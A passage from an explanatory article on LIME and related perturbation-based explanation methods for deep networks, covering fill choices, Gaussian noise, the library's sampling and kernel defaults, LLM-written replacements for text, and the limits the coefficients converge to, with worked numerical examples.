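# Local surrogate explanations (LIME) and Gaussian-noise perturbation in explaining deep networks

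## What a local surrogate explanation is

A local surrogate explanation explains one prediction of a machine-learning model using a second, much simpler model. To produce it, a person alters the input many times, records the complex model's output for each altered copy, and fits the simple model, usually a weighted sum, to those records. The fitted weights are the explanation. The simple model is a "surrogate" because it stands in for the complex one, and "local" because it only has to imitate the complex model on inputs close to the one in question. The best-known method is LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016). In *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of LIME's many variants, Knab, Marton and colleagues counted 21,343 papers citing LIME by January 2025 and listed applications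 in healthcare, finance and manufacturing.

*Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, written by LIME's inventors for a wider readership and published by O'Reilly, uses a picture of a tree frog as an example. Inception, Google's image-recognition network, ranks "tree frog" first for this picture and gives lower probabilities to "pool table" and "balloon". A user who has only that ranking may reasonably want to know which parts of the picture led to it, since it could have been the frog or the green background.

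An image classifier gives each category in its training data a score, usually a probability between 0 and 1, and these scores determine the ranking. The label on the screen is the category with the highest score, even if that score is low. For another picture, Ribeiro and colleagues report that Inception's top three categories were "electric guitar" at 0.32, "acoustic guitar" at 0.24 and "Labrador" at 0.21. LIME explains one score at a time, so they made a separate explanation for each of the three, and the patches that support "Labrador" need not be the same as those that support "electric guitar".

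An attribution is a number given to each part of the input for its contribution to the score. For pictures the parts are normally superpixels, which are connected patches of similar pixels; for text they are words. The model itself may compute with different quantities, such as thousands of numbers that mean nothing to a reader. For "tree frog", the patches with the highest attributions lay mainly on the frog's face, which removes the worry that the model relied on the background, at least for this picture. LIME's inventors suggested that "pool table" got its score because the frog's hands and eyes look rather like billiard balls, especially against green. This is their own interpretation of the patches, since the method only gives each patch a number and doesn't test whether the resemblance affected the score.

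Attributions are most useful when a model is right for a bad reason. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell newsgroup messages about atheism from those about Christianity, and it was correct on 94% of held-out messages. The explanation of one message revealed a problem that the accuracy figure did not, because it put weight on "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which are irrelevant words from the message header. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group.

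A local explanation concerns one prediction, such as one patient's diagnosis, whereas a global explanation describes a model's behaviour over a whole dataset. The two can differ a good deal. *Model-Agnostic Interpretability of Machine Learning* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), a companion paper, gives the example of a neural network that classified the sentence "This is not bad" as positive. LIME gave positive weight to both "not" and "bad". Those weights are reasonable for that sentence, because the two words together express the praise, but they would be absurd as a description of how the network treats "bad" in general. LIME does not attempt a global description because a simple model has a much better chance of imitating a complex one over a small neighbourhood than everywhere at once.

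LIME only needs to submit inputs to a model and read the scores, without access to the model's internals. Any classifier allows this, whether it is a deep network, a forest of decision trees or a commercial service behind a web interface. This is what "model-agnostic" means. Ribeiro and colleagues argue that this property lets engineers choose the most accurate model available, replace it later without retraining the users, and compare two very different models through explanations of the same form. They concede that a black box with an approximate explanation may be unacceptable where law or ethics demands an exact one. Some authors use the term more loosely. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, call their method model-agnostic although it computes the model's gradient (how the score responds to tiny changes in each input value),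 which someone who can only send queries cannot get directly.

### From one grey square to many missing parts

The idea of covering part of an input to find out whether it matters is older than LIME. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013; conference paper 2014), Zeiler and Fergus wanted to know whether an image network locates the object it names or merely relies on the surroundings. They used single-patch occlusion, moving a grey square across a picture and recording the probability that the network still gave to the correct class at each position. A map of these probabilities has low values wherever the square hides something important.

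In a picture of a small dog with a ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and the top label became "tennis ball" if the ball was still visible. In a picture of a car, lettering on the bodywork produced the strongest response in one of the network's upper layers, but the final score was most sensitive to covering the wheel. In that picture, at least, a strong internal response was a poor guide to what the output depended on, whereas occlusion measures the effect on the output directly.

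Covering one patch at a time can miss parts that matter. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a classifier gives "tree frog" a score of 0.9 whenever the face or the feet are visible and 0.1 when both are hidden. Hiding only the face or only the feet leaves the score at 0.9, so occlusion gives both an attribution of zero, although they are the only parts that affect the score. A weighted sum can instead be fitted to the scores for all four combinations, counting each equally. The average score is 0.9 with the face present and (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 0.5 with it absent, so the face gets a weight of 0.4, and by symmetry so do the feet. The fit is not exact (it gives the intact picture a score of 1.1, an impossible probability), but it identifies the two parts that matter. Ribeiro and colleagues found the same problem when they tested a rival procedure that deletes words from product reviews one after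 another. It did badly on decision trees because changing a single word often left the prediction unchanged.

LIME removes many parts of an image at once. It blanks out a random selection of superpixels, queries the model, repeats this many times, and fits a linear model to the results, weighting the copies closest to the original most heavily. It samples combinations because there are too many to try them all. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019) uses 50 superpixels by default, which gives 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) possible combinations, and samples 1,000 of them.

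In 2016, LIME combined two existing ideas. Ribeiro and colleagues cite Craven and Shavlik (1996) and Baehrens and colleagues (2010) for training an interpretable model on a black box's predictions, and Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) for altering inputs and observing the response. According to them, the earlier surrogates approximated the whole black box and were either unreadable or too crude. LIME's surrogate approximates the black box only in the neighbourhood of one input.

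### Something has to fill the gap

An ordinary network needs a whole picture as input, so these methods can only simulate "removing" part of one. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), which identifies 26 explanation methods that depend on simulated removal, describes a trained model as a function $f(x_1, \dots, x_d)$ of all its inputs. Removal requires a function that accepts any subset of the inputs and is unaffected by the others, and most trained models do not come with one.

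For example, the network that Zeiler and Fergus used takes a picture of 224 by 224 pixels in three colour channels, which is 150,528 numbers. Each filter in its first layer computes a weighted sum of the 147 numbers in a block of 7 by 7 pixels across the three channels. The sum requires all 147 numbers, and none of them can be set to a value that means "nothing here", because even zero represents a colour.

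So something must go into the gap. If the mask $m$ is 1 for the pixels to keep and 0 for the pixels to remove, the altered picture at pixel $u$ is

$$\tilde{x}(u) = m(u)\,x(u) + (1 - m(u))\,r(u),$$

where $r$ is the fill. The original LIME paper used grey. In the LIME software, according to Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, the default is the mean colour of each superpixel. *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2016) credits Zhou and colleagues with an early variant of occlusion that replaced the grey square with a patch of random pixel values. Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022), in *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, add black, random colours and blur to the list, and remark that there is no clear justification for treating any of these as a good approximation of absence.

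The choice of fill affects the attributions. Garreau and Mardaoui point out that a superpixel can get an attribution near zero when the fill happens to resemble it, however important the superpixel is to the prediction. For example, replacing a plain patch of green skin with a mean-colour fill changes almost nothing. A more conspicuous fill produces an out-of-distribution input, meaning one unlike anything in the training data. The score then reflects the fill's effect on the network as well as the loss of the frog's face. Jain and colleagues call the resulting distortion missingness bias.

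A fill of "zero" can mean different colours depending on how the images are preprocessed, so anyone using one has to know which colour it produces. Covert and colleagues list single-patch occlusion among the methods that set features to zero, whereas Zeiler and Fergus describe a grey square. The two descriptions are probably closer than they look, because Zeiler and Fergus subtracted the average training image from every picture before it entered the network, so a zero at that stage stands for the average colour. In a network without that step, zero would be black.

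Sources disagree about whether text has the same problem. Jain and colleagues say that words are easy to remove from a sentence. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, say that one often cannot truly delete words or pixels, and in their experiments they replaced each removed word with a placeholder string. Jain and colleagues are right in the narrow sense that a language model will accept a shorter sentence, but a sentence with half its words deleted is still unlike ordinary text.

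The one exception for pictures is the vision transformer, a network that cuts the picture into patches and processes them as a set of tokens, each with a label for its position. Jain and colleagues removed regions by dropping the corresponding tokens, which required no fill, but they had to modify how the network processes its input. Sridhar and colleagues note that such changes are impossible for a model available only through a provider's interface. Query-only methods are most useful in that setting, and their users still have to pick a fill.

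### Four uses of the word "Gaussian"

One option for the fill is Gaussian noise. The term can be confusing because the literature calls four different operations "Gaussian", after the same bell-shaped curve.

- Gaussian noise as a fill puts into each removed pixel a value drawn independently from a normal distribution, so that $r(u)$ is pure noise and none of the original content survives there; Fong and Vedaldi give it as one of three ways to delete a region, next to a constant colour and blur.
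- Additive Gaussian noise leaves the picture in place and adds a random value to its pixels, $x + \varepsilon$, as in SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradient maps over many noisy copies.
- Gaussian blur involves no randomness: it replaces each pixel with an average of its surroundings, weighted by a bell curve, and as Covert and colleagues observe, it fails to remove large, smooth objects such as mountains.
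- The Gaussian proximity weight alters no pixels whatever, since it only decides how much each altered copy counts in the fit, by the formula $\exp(-d^2/2\nu^2)$, where $d$ is the copy's distance from the original and $\nu$ is the kernel width.

The notation is also confusing. Ribeiro and colleagues write the proximity weight as $\exp(-D^2/\sigma^2)$, where $\sigma$ is the kernel width, although that letter normally denotes the standard deviation of noise. The version with $\nu$ comes from Garreau and Mardaoui, who give 0.25 as the software's default for images. Their formula has an extra factor of 2, so the same weighting in the original notation has a $\sigma$ of about 0.35. Copying a width from one paper into the other's formula therefore makes the neighbourhood narrower or wider than intended.

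## Building the explanation step by step

A surrogate that imitates the complex model more closely usually needs more terms, which makes it harder to read. Ribeiro and colleagues balance fidelity against simplicity in one objective:

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g)$$

Here $x$ is the input whose prediction is being explained, and $f$ is the complex model's score for one class. $G$ is a family of simple models, such as all linear models, and $g$ is one member of it. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly $g$ approximates $f$ near $x$, and the proximity weight $\pi_x$ defines what counts as near. $\Omega(g)$ measures how complicated $g$ is, for example by the number of non-zero coefficients in a linear model or the depth of a decision tree. The notation arg min means "the $g$ that makes this sum smallest", and that $g$ is the explanation, $\xi(x)$.

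For a linear model the loss is a weighted sum of squared errors:

$$\mathcal{L}(f,g,\pi_x)=\sum_{z}\pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(x_z)-g(z)\bigr)^2, \qquad g(z)=\beta_0+\beta_1 z_1+\dots+\beta_d z_d$$

The mask $z$ has one entry for each of the $d$ superpixels, and $x_z$ is the altered picture that the mask produces. The complex model takes $x_z$ as input, while $g$ takes only $z$. Each coefficient of $g$ therefore belongs to a patch that a person can look at, but the explanation can only be expressed in terms of which patches are present or absent. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", which such an explanation cannot describe because the tone covers the entire picture.

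### The procedure for an image

The LIME library's image code differs from the 2016 paper in several places. Garreau and Mardaoui describe what the code does by default, and the library's documentation lists the settings.

The code first divides the picture into superpixels with an algorithm called quickshift, which treats every pixel as a point in five dimensions, three for colour and two for position. Two pixels are therefore close if they look alike and lie near each other. Quickshift estimates how crowded the area around each point is, then links each point to the nearest one in a more crowded area, leaving out any link longer than a set maximum. Each group of linked pixels forms a superpixel. VLFeat's *Quick shift superpixels*, a tutorial for another implementation, describes the three settings: a ratio that weights colour against position, a kernel size for estimating the crowding,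 and the maximum distance. Lowering the maximum distance gives more and smaller superpixels. In *Using Stratified Sampling to Improve LIME Image Explanations*, Rashid, Amparore and colleagues (2024) divided a picture of a hyena into 50 superpixels with a maximum distance of about 8.7 and into 200 with about 3.6.

Next, the code draws a mask for each altered copy, keeping each superpixel independently with probability 1/2. It fills each removed superpixel with its mean colour, or with a fixed colour if the user supplies one, and runs the model on the copy. The default of 1,000 copies gives a table with 1,000 rows, each holding a mask and a score $y_i$. The first row is the unaltered picture.

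Each row then gets a proximity weight. The code measures the cosine distance between the row's mask and the mask of all ones, which is one minus the cosine of the angle between them. For a mask that removes $s$ of the $d$ superpixels, this distance works out as $1-\sqrt{1-s/d}$, so the Gaussian proximity weight becomes

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{\bigl(1-\sqrt{1-s/d}\,\bigr)^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

with $\nu$ at its default of 0.25. Only the share of removed superpixels enters this formula. It makes no difference which ones they are or how much of the picture they cover.

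The fit itself is a ridge regression, which chooses the coefficients that minimise

$$\sum_{i}\pi_i\,\bigl(y_i-g(z_i)\bigr)^2+\lambda\sum_j\beta_j^2$$

The second term penalises large coefficients, which pulls all the coefficients slightly towards zero. This keeps the fit stable when the copies contain too little information to separate the effects of two patches. The default penalty $\lambda$ is 1.

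Finally, the program highlights the superpixels with the largest positive coefficients, five by default. It can also show superpixels with negative coefficients, whose presence lowers the score. The fitting routine also returns the surrogate's prediction for the original picture and an R² value, the share of the variation in the scores that the linear model accounts for.

### An example with three superpixels

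With only three superpixels there are 2³ = 8 possible masks, so one can list them all instead of sampling. Suppose the superpixels are a frog's face, its feet and a leaf, and that the score for "tree frog" follows an invented rule:

$$f = 0.1 + 0.4\,z_1 + 0.4\,z_1 z_2$$

The face adds 0.4 on its own. The feet add another 0.4, but only if the face is visible, and the leaf adds nothing. The weights come from the formula above. For example, if two of the three patches are missing, the distance is $1-\sqrt{1/3} = 0.423$, and the weight is $\exp(-0.423^2/0.125) = 0.240$.

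| Face, feet, leaf | Model's score | Proximity weight | Surrogate fitted with these weights | Surrogate fitted with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.87 | 0.8 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 0.9 | 0.764 | 0.86 | 0.8 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 0.5 | 0.764 | 0.56 | 0.6 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0.1 | 0.764 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 0.5 | 0.240 | 0.56 | 0.6 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0.1 | 0.240 | 0.16 | 0.2 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.1 | 0.240 | −0.15 | 0 |
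| 0, 0, 0 | 0.1 | 0.0003 | −0.15 | 0 |

Least squares without a ridge penalty gives coefficients of about 0.71 for the face, 0.31 for the feet and 0.003 for the leaf, with a constant of −0.15. If all eight masks count equally, the coefficients are 0.6, 0.2 and 0, and the constant is 0.

The two answers differ because the effect of the face depends on the feet. Revealing the face raises the score by 0.8 if the feet are visible and by 0.4 if they are not, but a linear model has only one coefficient for the face. With equal weights, the feet are visible half the time, so the face's coefficient is 0.4 + 0.4/2 = 0.6. The feet's coefficient is 0.4/2 = 0.2, because they only matter in the half of the copies that contain the face. The proximity weights favour copies with most patches still in place, and copies with visible feet now make up 69% of the total weight. The face's coefficient therefore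 moves towards 0.8, the drop in score from covering only the face in the intact picture. As the kernel gets narrower, the coefficients approach 0.8, 0.4 and 0, which are the single-patch occlusion values. The kernel width therefore partly determines whether the explanation describes this picture with very little missing or an average over pictures with a great deal missing.

The leaf's coefficient of 0.003 is a by-product of the fit. With equal weights, the presence of one patch carries no information about the others, but under the proximity weights, a copy that lacks one patch is more likely to contain the rest. Because a linear formula cannot reproduce the product $z_1z_2$ exactly, the fit then assigns a little of the leftover error to the leaf. A very small coefficient is therefore not evidence that the model uses a patch.

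The table also shows where the weighted surrogate is inaccurate. It gives −0.15, an impossible probability, for both the leaf alone and the empty picture. The error on the empty picture adds almost nothing to the weighted loss because that picture's weight is 0.0003. The weighted R² is 0.95, against 0.91 for the fit with equal weights.

A ridge penalty of 1 would change these numbers substantially, but only because there are so few copies. For $n$ equally weighted copies with independent coin tosses, a ridge penalty of $\lambda$ multiplies every coefficient by $\frac{n/4}{n/4+\lambda}$. With $\lambda = 1$, this factor is 0.996 for 1,000 copies but 2/3 for eight, which would turn 0.6 and 0.2 into 0.4 and 0.13.

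### Reasons to change the defaults

Other programs that offer LIME use quite different settings. DIANNA's *lime_image* is a wrapper around the LIME library, and DEEL documents a separate implementation.

| Program | Altered copies | Distance | Kernel width | Ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME library, images | 1,000 | cosine | 0.25 | 1 |
| DIANNA, images | 5,000 | the library's | 25 | the library's |
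| DEEL | 150 | Euclidean | 45 | 2 |

Using more copies mostly improves precision but takes longer, since each copy requires one query to the model. Ribeiro and colleagues reported in 2016 that explaining one prediction of the Inception network took around ten minutes, whereas explaining one from a random forest of 1,000 trees took under three seconds on a laptop, even with 5,000 copies. The number of copies should also grow with the number of superpixels, because too few copies make the attributions vary from one run to the next. A thousand copies amount to 20 per coefficient with 50 superpixels but only five with 200. DEEL's 150 copies suit a coarse segmentation at best. Combined with its penalty of 2, they also shrink every coefficient by 5% or more.

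A stronger objection to the fair coin is that the neighbourhood it produces is barely local. With 100 superpixels, it keeps between 40 and 60 of them about 96% of the time. The chance of keeping 70 or more is roughly 4 in 100,000, so a run of 1,000 copies will usually contain no such copy. The proximity weights cannot correct this, because they mostly distinguish between pictures that are all about half destroyed. A copy with 40 superpixels removed gets a weight of 0.67, and one with 60 removed gets 0.34. The table also includes the unaltered picture, but its weight is 1, compared with a combined weight of about 500 for the rest.

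Ribeiro and colleagues avoided the problem in their 2016 paper by drawing the number of patches to keep uniformly at random and then choosing that many patches. With 100 patches, about a tenth of the copies would have ten or fewer missing.

Rashid and colleagues showed that the fair coin can produce a nearly uniform explanation when an image is divided into many superpixels. A network recognised the hyena with 99.46% probability. With 50 superpixels, the scores of the altered copies varied enough for the fit to single out part of the picture. With 200, the scores were nearly all alike, and the coefficients became tiny and almost uniform. Their remedy, stratified sampling, draws a new probability $q$ between 0 and 1 for each copy and keeps each superpixel with probability $q$, so every number of kept superpixels is equally likely. They compared it with the fair coin on 150 ImageNet photographs,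 using 50, 100, 150 and 200 superpixels and ten runs of each method. Stratified sampling produced a much wider range of scores, avoided most of the nearly uniform explanations and gave a higher R² on average.

Part of that improvement may be an artefact. To avoid bias, Rashid and colleagues multiply the weight of each copy by

$$\frac{(k+1)\binom{k}{i}}{2^k}$$

where $k$ is the number of superpixels and $i$ the number kept. This restores the proportions of the fair coin. For a copy with 90 of 100 patches in place the factor is about 10⁻¹⁵, so the copies near the original enter the table but have practically no influence on the fit. With unlimited copies both methods would arrive at the same coefficients. With 1,000 copies and 200 superpixels, the standard formula for effective sample size puts the reweighted copies at the equivalent of about 125 equally weighted ones, which is fewer than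 the number of coefficients. A fit with so little data tends to produce scattered coefficients and a flattering R², and those are two of the measures on which stratified sampling did better. On the other side, the averaged heat maps kept pointing to the same part of the hyena under all four segmentations, which noise alone would not do. Rashid and colleagues mention an alternative that gives every number of kept patches the same total weight. They did not test it, but it would let the nearby copies count.

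The kernel width matters most when patches interact, as the face and feet do in the example. According to the documentation of ELI5, another explanation library, neighbourhoods of different sizes can give opposite explanations. If the score were instead $f = 0.5 - 0.3z_1 + 0.4z_1z_2$, covering only the first patch would lower it by 0.1, so a very narrow kernel would give that patch a coefficient of +0.1. With equal weights, the coefficient would be −0.3 + 0.4/2 = −0.1. DIANNA's width of 25 amounts to equal weights, because the cosine distance never exceeds 1 and even the emptiest copy keeps a weight of 0.999. In the original example, the LIME library would therefore give the frog's face 0.71 and DIANNA would give it 0.6, though neither program has a bug.

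A very narrow kernel makes the fit depend on very little data. With 100 superpixels and $\nu$ = 0.1, a copy with half its patches missing has a weight of 0.014, and 1,000 copies together weigh about as much as 20 copies at full weight. With so little total weight, a ridge penalty of 1 shrinks every coefficient by roughly a sixth. A narrower kernel therefore works better with masks that remove fewer patches.

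A kernel width is also meaningful only relative to the distance measure used. The 2016 paper suggests the L2 (Euclidean) distance for images, and Knab and colleagues describe the standard kernel with the L2 distance between masks. A mask that removes a single patch is then at distance 1 from the original, so a width of 0.25 in their formula would give it a weight of $e^{-16}$, about one ten-millionth. With the cosine distance, removing a tiny patch counts as much as removing a large one. VisuaLIME's *image segmentation* guide therefore advises against using cosine distance with a segmentation method that produces pieces of very different sizes, and recommends computing distances between the images themselves.

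Rashid and colleagues divided a photograph of an indigo bunting, a small blue bird, into 84 superpixels and tried the mean colour as the fill. Most altered copies still got a high score, so the fit had little variation to explain, whereas a black fill produced scores across the whole range. A wide range doesn't prove that the explanation is better, because missingness bias can also widen it, whether the fill is black or Gaussian noise. The entry for the fill colour in the library's documentation reads "TODO", so users get little help with this choice.

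Of the defaults, the ridge penalty matters least as long as many copies have substantial weights. Users may want to change how the program shortens the explanation. The 2016 paper built a limit on length into the objective by setting $\Omega(g)$ to zero for models with at most $K$ non-zero coefficients and to infinity for all others. An exact solution would require trying every set of $K$ patches, so Ribeiro and colleagues used a shortcut called K-Lasso. Lasso is a regression that penalises the sum of the absolute values of the coefficients, which makes many of them exactly zero. K-Lasso starts with a penalty strong enough to make every coefficient zero, relaxes it until $K$ features have non-zero coefficients, and then fits ordinary least squares using only those features. Ribeiro and colleagues set $K$ to 10 for their picture of a dog with a guitar.

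The library's image code allows up to 100,000 features, in practice all of them, and ridge regression rarely makes a coefficient exactly zero, so the explanation is shortened only when it is displayed. Displaying only five patches hides the other coefficients, whereas fitting only five removes the other patches from the model and re-estimates the coefficients of those that remain. In the frog example, a weighted fit with the face as its only feature gives it a coefficient of 0.65 instead of 0.71. When asked to fit six or fewer features, the library chooses them by forward selection, adding one at a time. For more than six, it fits all the features once and keeps those with the largest coefficients.

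### Text

For text, the library by default treats all occurrences of a word as one feature and deletes them together. Another setting treats each position as a separate feature and replaces removed words with the string "UNKWORDZ". The documentation recommends this setting only for classifiers that use word order. Transformers, the networks behind most current language models, use word order, so by that rule the default is wrong for them.

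For text, LIME's code follows the sampling method in the 2016 paper. According to *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024), the code draws the number of words to remove uniformly, then picks that many words at random. Small and large deletions are equally common, so text does not have the shortage of nearby copies that affects images. For the four-word sentence "This is not bad", one copy in four has no words left, although its proximity weight is close to zero.

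The rest of the procedure is the same, with 5,000 copies and the ten most important words as defaults. The kernel width for text is 25, but the code multiplies the cosine distance by 100 before applying the kernel, so this width has the same effect as the 0.25 used for images.

A placeholder has the same weakness as a mean-colour fill. Lopardo and colleagues analysed a single-layer transformer and found that a word gets an attribution near zero when the network treats the word and the placeholder similarly, so they advise choosing the placeholder carefully. They also note that LIME replaces whole words, while many language models split words into smaller tokens, but they leave the consequences for later work.

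### Fluent replacements instead of deleted words

Deleting words at random can turn "The movie was bad" into "movie bad". To avoid such out-of-distribution inputs, *LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) keeps the masks but uses a large language model to fill the gaps. For each mask, the language model writes exactly one text. It must copy the kept words verbatim and replace the removed ones so that the sentence is fluent.

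Each explanation uses 20 such texts, compared with LIME's 5,000. The language model is instructed to preserve the classifier's original label in half of them and to push the other half towards a different label. In the second half, words that probably matter are more likely to be masked, and the prompt forbids synonyms because the model might otherwise replace "terrible" with "poor". Each text's proximity weight is the average of its similarity to the original in shared words and in meaning. A linear model fitted to the classifier's scores then gives the attributions, as in LIME.

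The rule of one text per mask addresses a problem in an earlier method, LLiMe, which has a language model paraphrase the sentence freely. A free paraphrase may change the vocabulary, grammar and tone at once, so the fit cannot separate their effects on the score.

Mihaila and colleagues tested LIME-LLM on classifiers built from BERT, a transformer from 2018, with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the writer. They used 50 correctly classified texts from each of three tasks: sentiment in film reviews (SST-2), toxic language (HateXplain) and ungrammatical sentences (CoLA). People had marked the words that justify each label, and the main measure was ROC-AUC, the probability that a marked word gets a higher attribution than an unmarked one. Random attributions would score 0.5. The comparison included Partition SHAP, which also removes words but distributes the score using a rule from game theory, and Integrated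 Gradients, which needs access to the model's internals.

| Method | Sentiment | Toxic language | Grammar |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.336 | 0.255 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.480 | 0.391 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.521 | 0.544 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.579 | 0.540 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.627 | 0.598 |

LIME-LLM has the highest value in every column. On a second measure, the area under the precision-recall curve, Integrated Gradients scored higher than LIME-LLM on sentiment (0.483 against 0.425) and slightly higher on toxic language (0.491 against 0.485). Mihaila and colleagues attribute this to the language model changing whole phrases to keep a sentence natural, which spreads the importance over several words where people had marked only one.

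Mihaila and colleagues report that LIME-LLM improves on ordinary LIME by 34% to 135%, but the LIME figures look wrong. A value of 0.255 is far below chance, and reversing LIME's ranking would have scored 0.745, better than any method in the table. One possible cause is that the library explains class 1 by default. In CoLA's usual coding class 1 means "acceptable", and all the CoLA test sentences were unacceptable, so the offending words would get the lowest attributions. The sentiment texts were half positive and half negative, so the same error would average out near 0.5, which fits LIME's score of 0.510. This explanation is a guess from the pattern of the numbers. Mihaila and colleagues also give 0.75 as LIME's default kernel width, whereas the documentation gives 25 for text. When Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on simple classifiers of product reviews, it recovered more than 90% of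 the words that the classifiers used. Partition SHAP is the safer comparison, and LIME-LLM scores between 0.05 and 0.15 higher than it.

Agreement with people is also an indirect test of an explanation. The newsgroup classifier relied on the word "Posting", which nobody would mark as a reason to call a message atheist, so a truthful explanation would lose points. LIME-LLM might also gain points it doesn't deserve. The language model's learned associations between words and sentiment influence which words it changes and how, so some of the agreement may come from those associations and not from the classifier's behaviour. Testing LIME-LLM on a classifier known to rely on an unreasonable cue would help to separate the two.

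The scores also varied with the model used as the writer and with the proximity weight. With GPT-4.1 as the writer instead of Claude, the sentiment score fell from 0.681 to 0.578, while Gemini 3 Flash matched Claude on sentiment and did better on toxic language. Mihaila and colleagues recommend averaging the two similarities in the proximity weight, but their figures support this only for toxic language. Shared words alone did better than the average on grammar (0.622 against 0.598), and similarity of meaning alone did better on sentiment (0.697 against 0.681). With 50 texts for each task, differences of this size may be due to chance.

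## What the coefficients measure

The frog example can be checked by hand, unlike a photograph with dozens of superpixels. Garreau and Mardaoui derived the values that image LIME's coefficients approach as the number of copies grows. They then applied this result to two models simple enough that the right explanation is obvious, because a method that failed on them would deserve little trust with a deep network.

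### The values that a long run approaches

Two runs on the same picture draw different masks, so their coefficients differ slightly. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that these differences die out as the number of copies grows, provided the model's scores are bounded. The coefficients settle on a fixed vector that depends on the model, the picture, the superpixels, the fill and the kernel width. The proof leaves out the ridge penalty, which has little effect with 1,000 copies. For superpixel $j$ the limit is

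$$\beta_j = a\,\mathbb{E}[\pi f] + b\,\mathbb{E}[\pi z_j f] + c\sum_{k\neq j}\mathbb{E}[\pi z_k f]$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all possible masks, $f$ is the model's score for the altered picture and $\pi$ is the proximity weight. The term with $z_j$ includes only the altered pictures that contain superpixel $j$, and the sum has a similar term for each of the other superpixels. The constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ depend only on the number of superpixels and the kernel width, so the model affects the result only through the averages.

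The explanation of a sum of models is therefore the sum of their explanations. For example, a random forest averages the outputs of many decision trees, so its coefficients are the averages of the trees' coefficients. *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions* (Lin, Covert and Lee, 2023) describes a similar property for a family of methods that includes single-patch occlusion. In these methods, each attribution is a weighted sum of the model's scores on the altered inputs, with weights that do not depend on the model. Two networks with the same scores on every altered input therefore get the same explanation, even if they compute those scores differently.

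The theorem includes a number of copies that is certain to be enough. For scores between 0 and 1 it is

$$n \ge \frac{2^{21}\,d^7\,e^{4/\nu^2}}{\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{8d}{\eta}$$

where $d$ is the number of superpixels, $\epsilon$ the tolerated distance from the limit and $\eta$ the tolerated chance of exceeding it. At the default width of 0.25, the factor $e^{4/\nu^2}$ is $e^{64}$, or about 6×10²⁷. With 60 superpixels, a distance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of exceeding it, the formula asks for about 3×10⁴⁹ copies, so it guarantees nothing about any run that a person could carry out.

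LIME may need far fewer copies than the bound requires. The exponential factor arises because the proof allows for every copy having the weight of a completely erased picture, $e^{-8}$ or about 0.0003, and the inverse of this weight enters the bound to the eighth power. Typical weights are around 0.5. An experiment suggests that 1,000 copies can be enough. When Garreau and Mardaoui ran LIME five times on handwritten digits with simple models, the coefficients were close to the predicted values. Those digits had only a handful of superpixels, so the result is weaker evidence for a photograph with 200.

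### The wide-kernel formula

The limit becomes much simpler when the kernel is so wide that every copy has a weight of practically 1. The constants are then $a=-2$, $b=4$ and $c=0$. Since superpixel $j$ is present in half the copies, $\mathbb{E}[z_j f]$ is half the mean score of the copies that contain it, and the formula reduces to

$$\beta_j = 2\,\bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid z_j = 1] - \mathbb{E}[f]\bigr)$$

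This is twice the difference between the mean score with superpixel $j$ present and the overall mean. The overall mean lies halfway between the means with and without the superpixel, so doubling gives the full difference between them.

For the frog rule, $f = 0.1 + 0.4z_1 + 0.4z_1z_2$, the overall mean is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.4, because $z_1$ equals 1 half the time and $z_1z_2$ equals 1 a quarter of the time. With the face present, the mean is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, so the face's coefficient is 2 × (0.7 − 0.4) = 0.6. With the feet present, the mean is 0.1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.5, so the feet's coefficient is 2 × (0.5 − 0.4) = 0.2. The leaf doesn't change the mean, so its coefficient is zero. The fit with equal weights produced the same coefficients.

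Covert and colleagues show that an unweighted fit over all masks gives the Banzhaf value, a quantity from game theory that was first used to measure voting power. A superpixel's Banzhaf value is the average increase in the score when that superpixel is added to each combination of the others. For the face, this average is again 0.6. *Kernel Banzhaf* (2024) estimates Banzhaf values by fitting a linear model to random masks. Its estimates improved when each mask was paired with its complement, which keeps exactly the superpixels that the mask removes. The same pairing should help LIME with a wide kernel, without requiring additional queries.

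The text version has a slightly different limit. For long documents and a wide kernel, Lopardo and colleagues give it as

$$\beta_j = 3\,\Bigl(\mathbb{E}[f \mid j \text{ kept}] - \frac{1}{d}\sum_k \mathbb{E}[f \mid k \text{ kept}]\Bigr)$$

which compares the mean score with word $j$ kept to the average of the same figure over all $d$ words. The reason is that the text code draws the number of removed words uniformly. A copy that still contains a particular word is then likely to be a lightly cut one, with about two-thirds of the other words in place. The score may therefore be higher whenever any word survives, and the formula subtracts this shared effect.

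### An average over half-erased pictures

The wide-kernel formula would be of limited interest if the default kernel behaved very differently, but for images it hardly does. The ImageNet photographs in Garreau and Mardaoui's experiments had 60 superpixels on average. A typical copy of such a photograph lacks 30 of them, and its proximity weight is

$$\exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{0.5})^2}{2\times 0.25^2}\right) \approx 0.50$$

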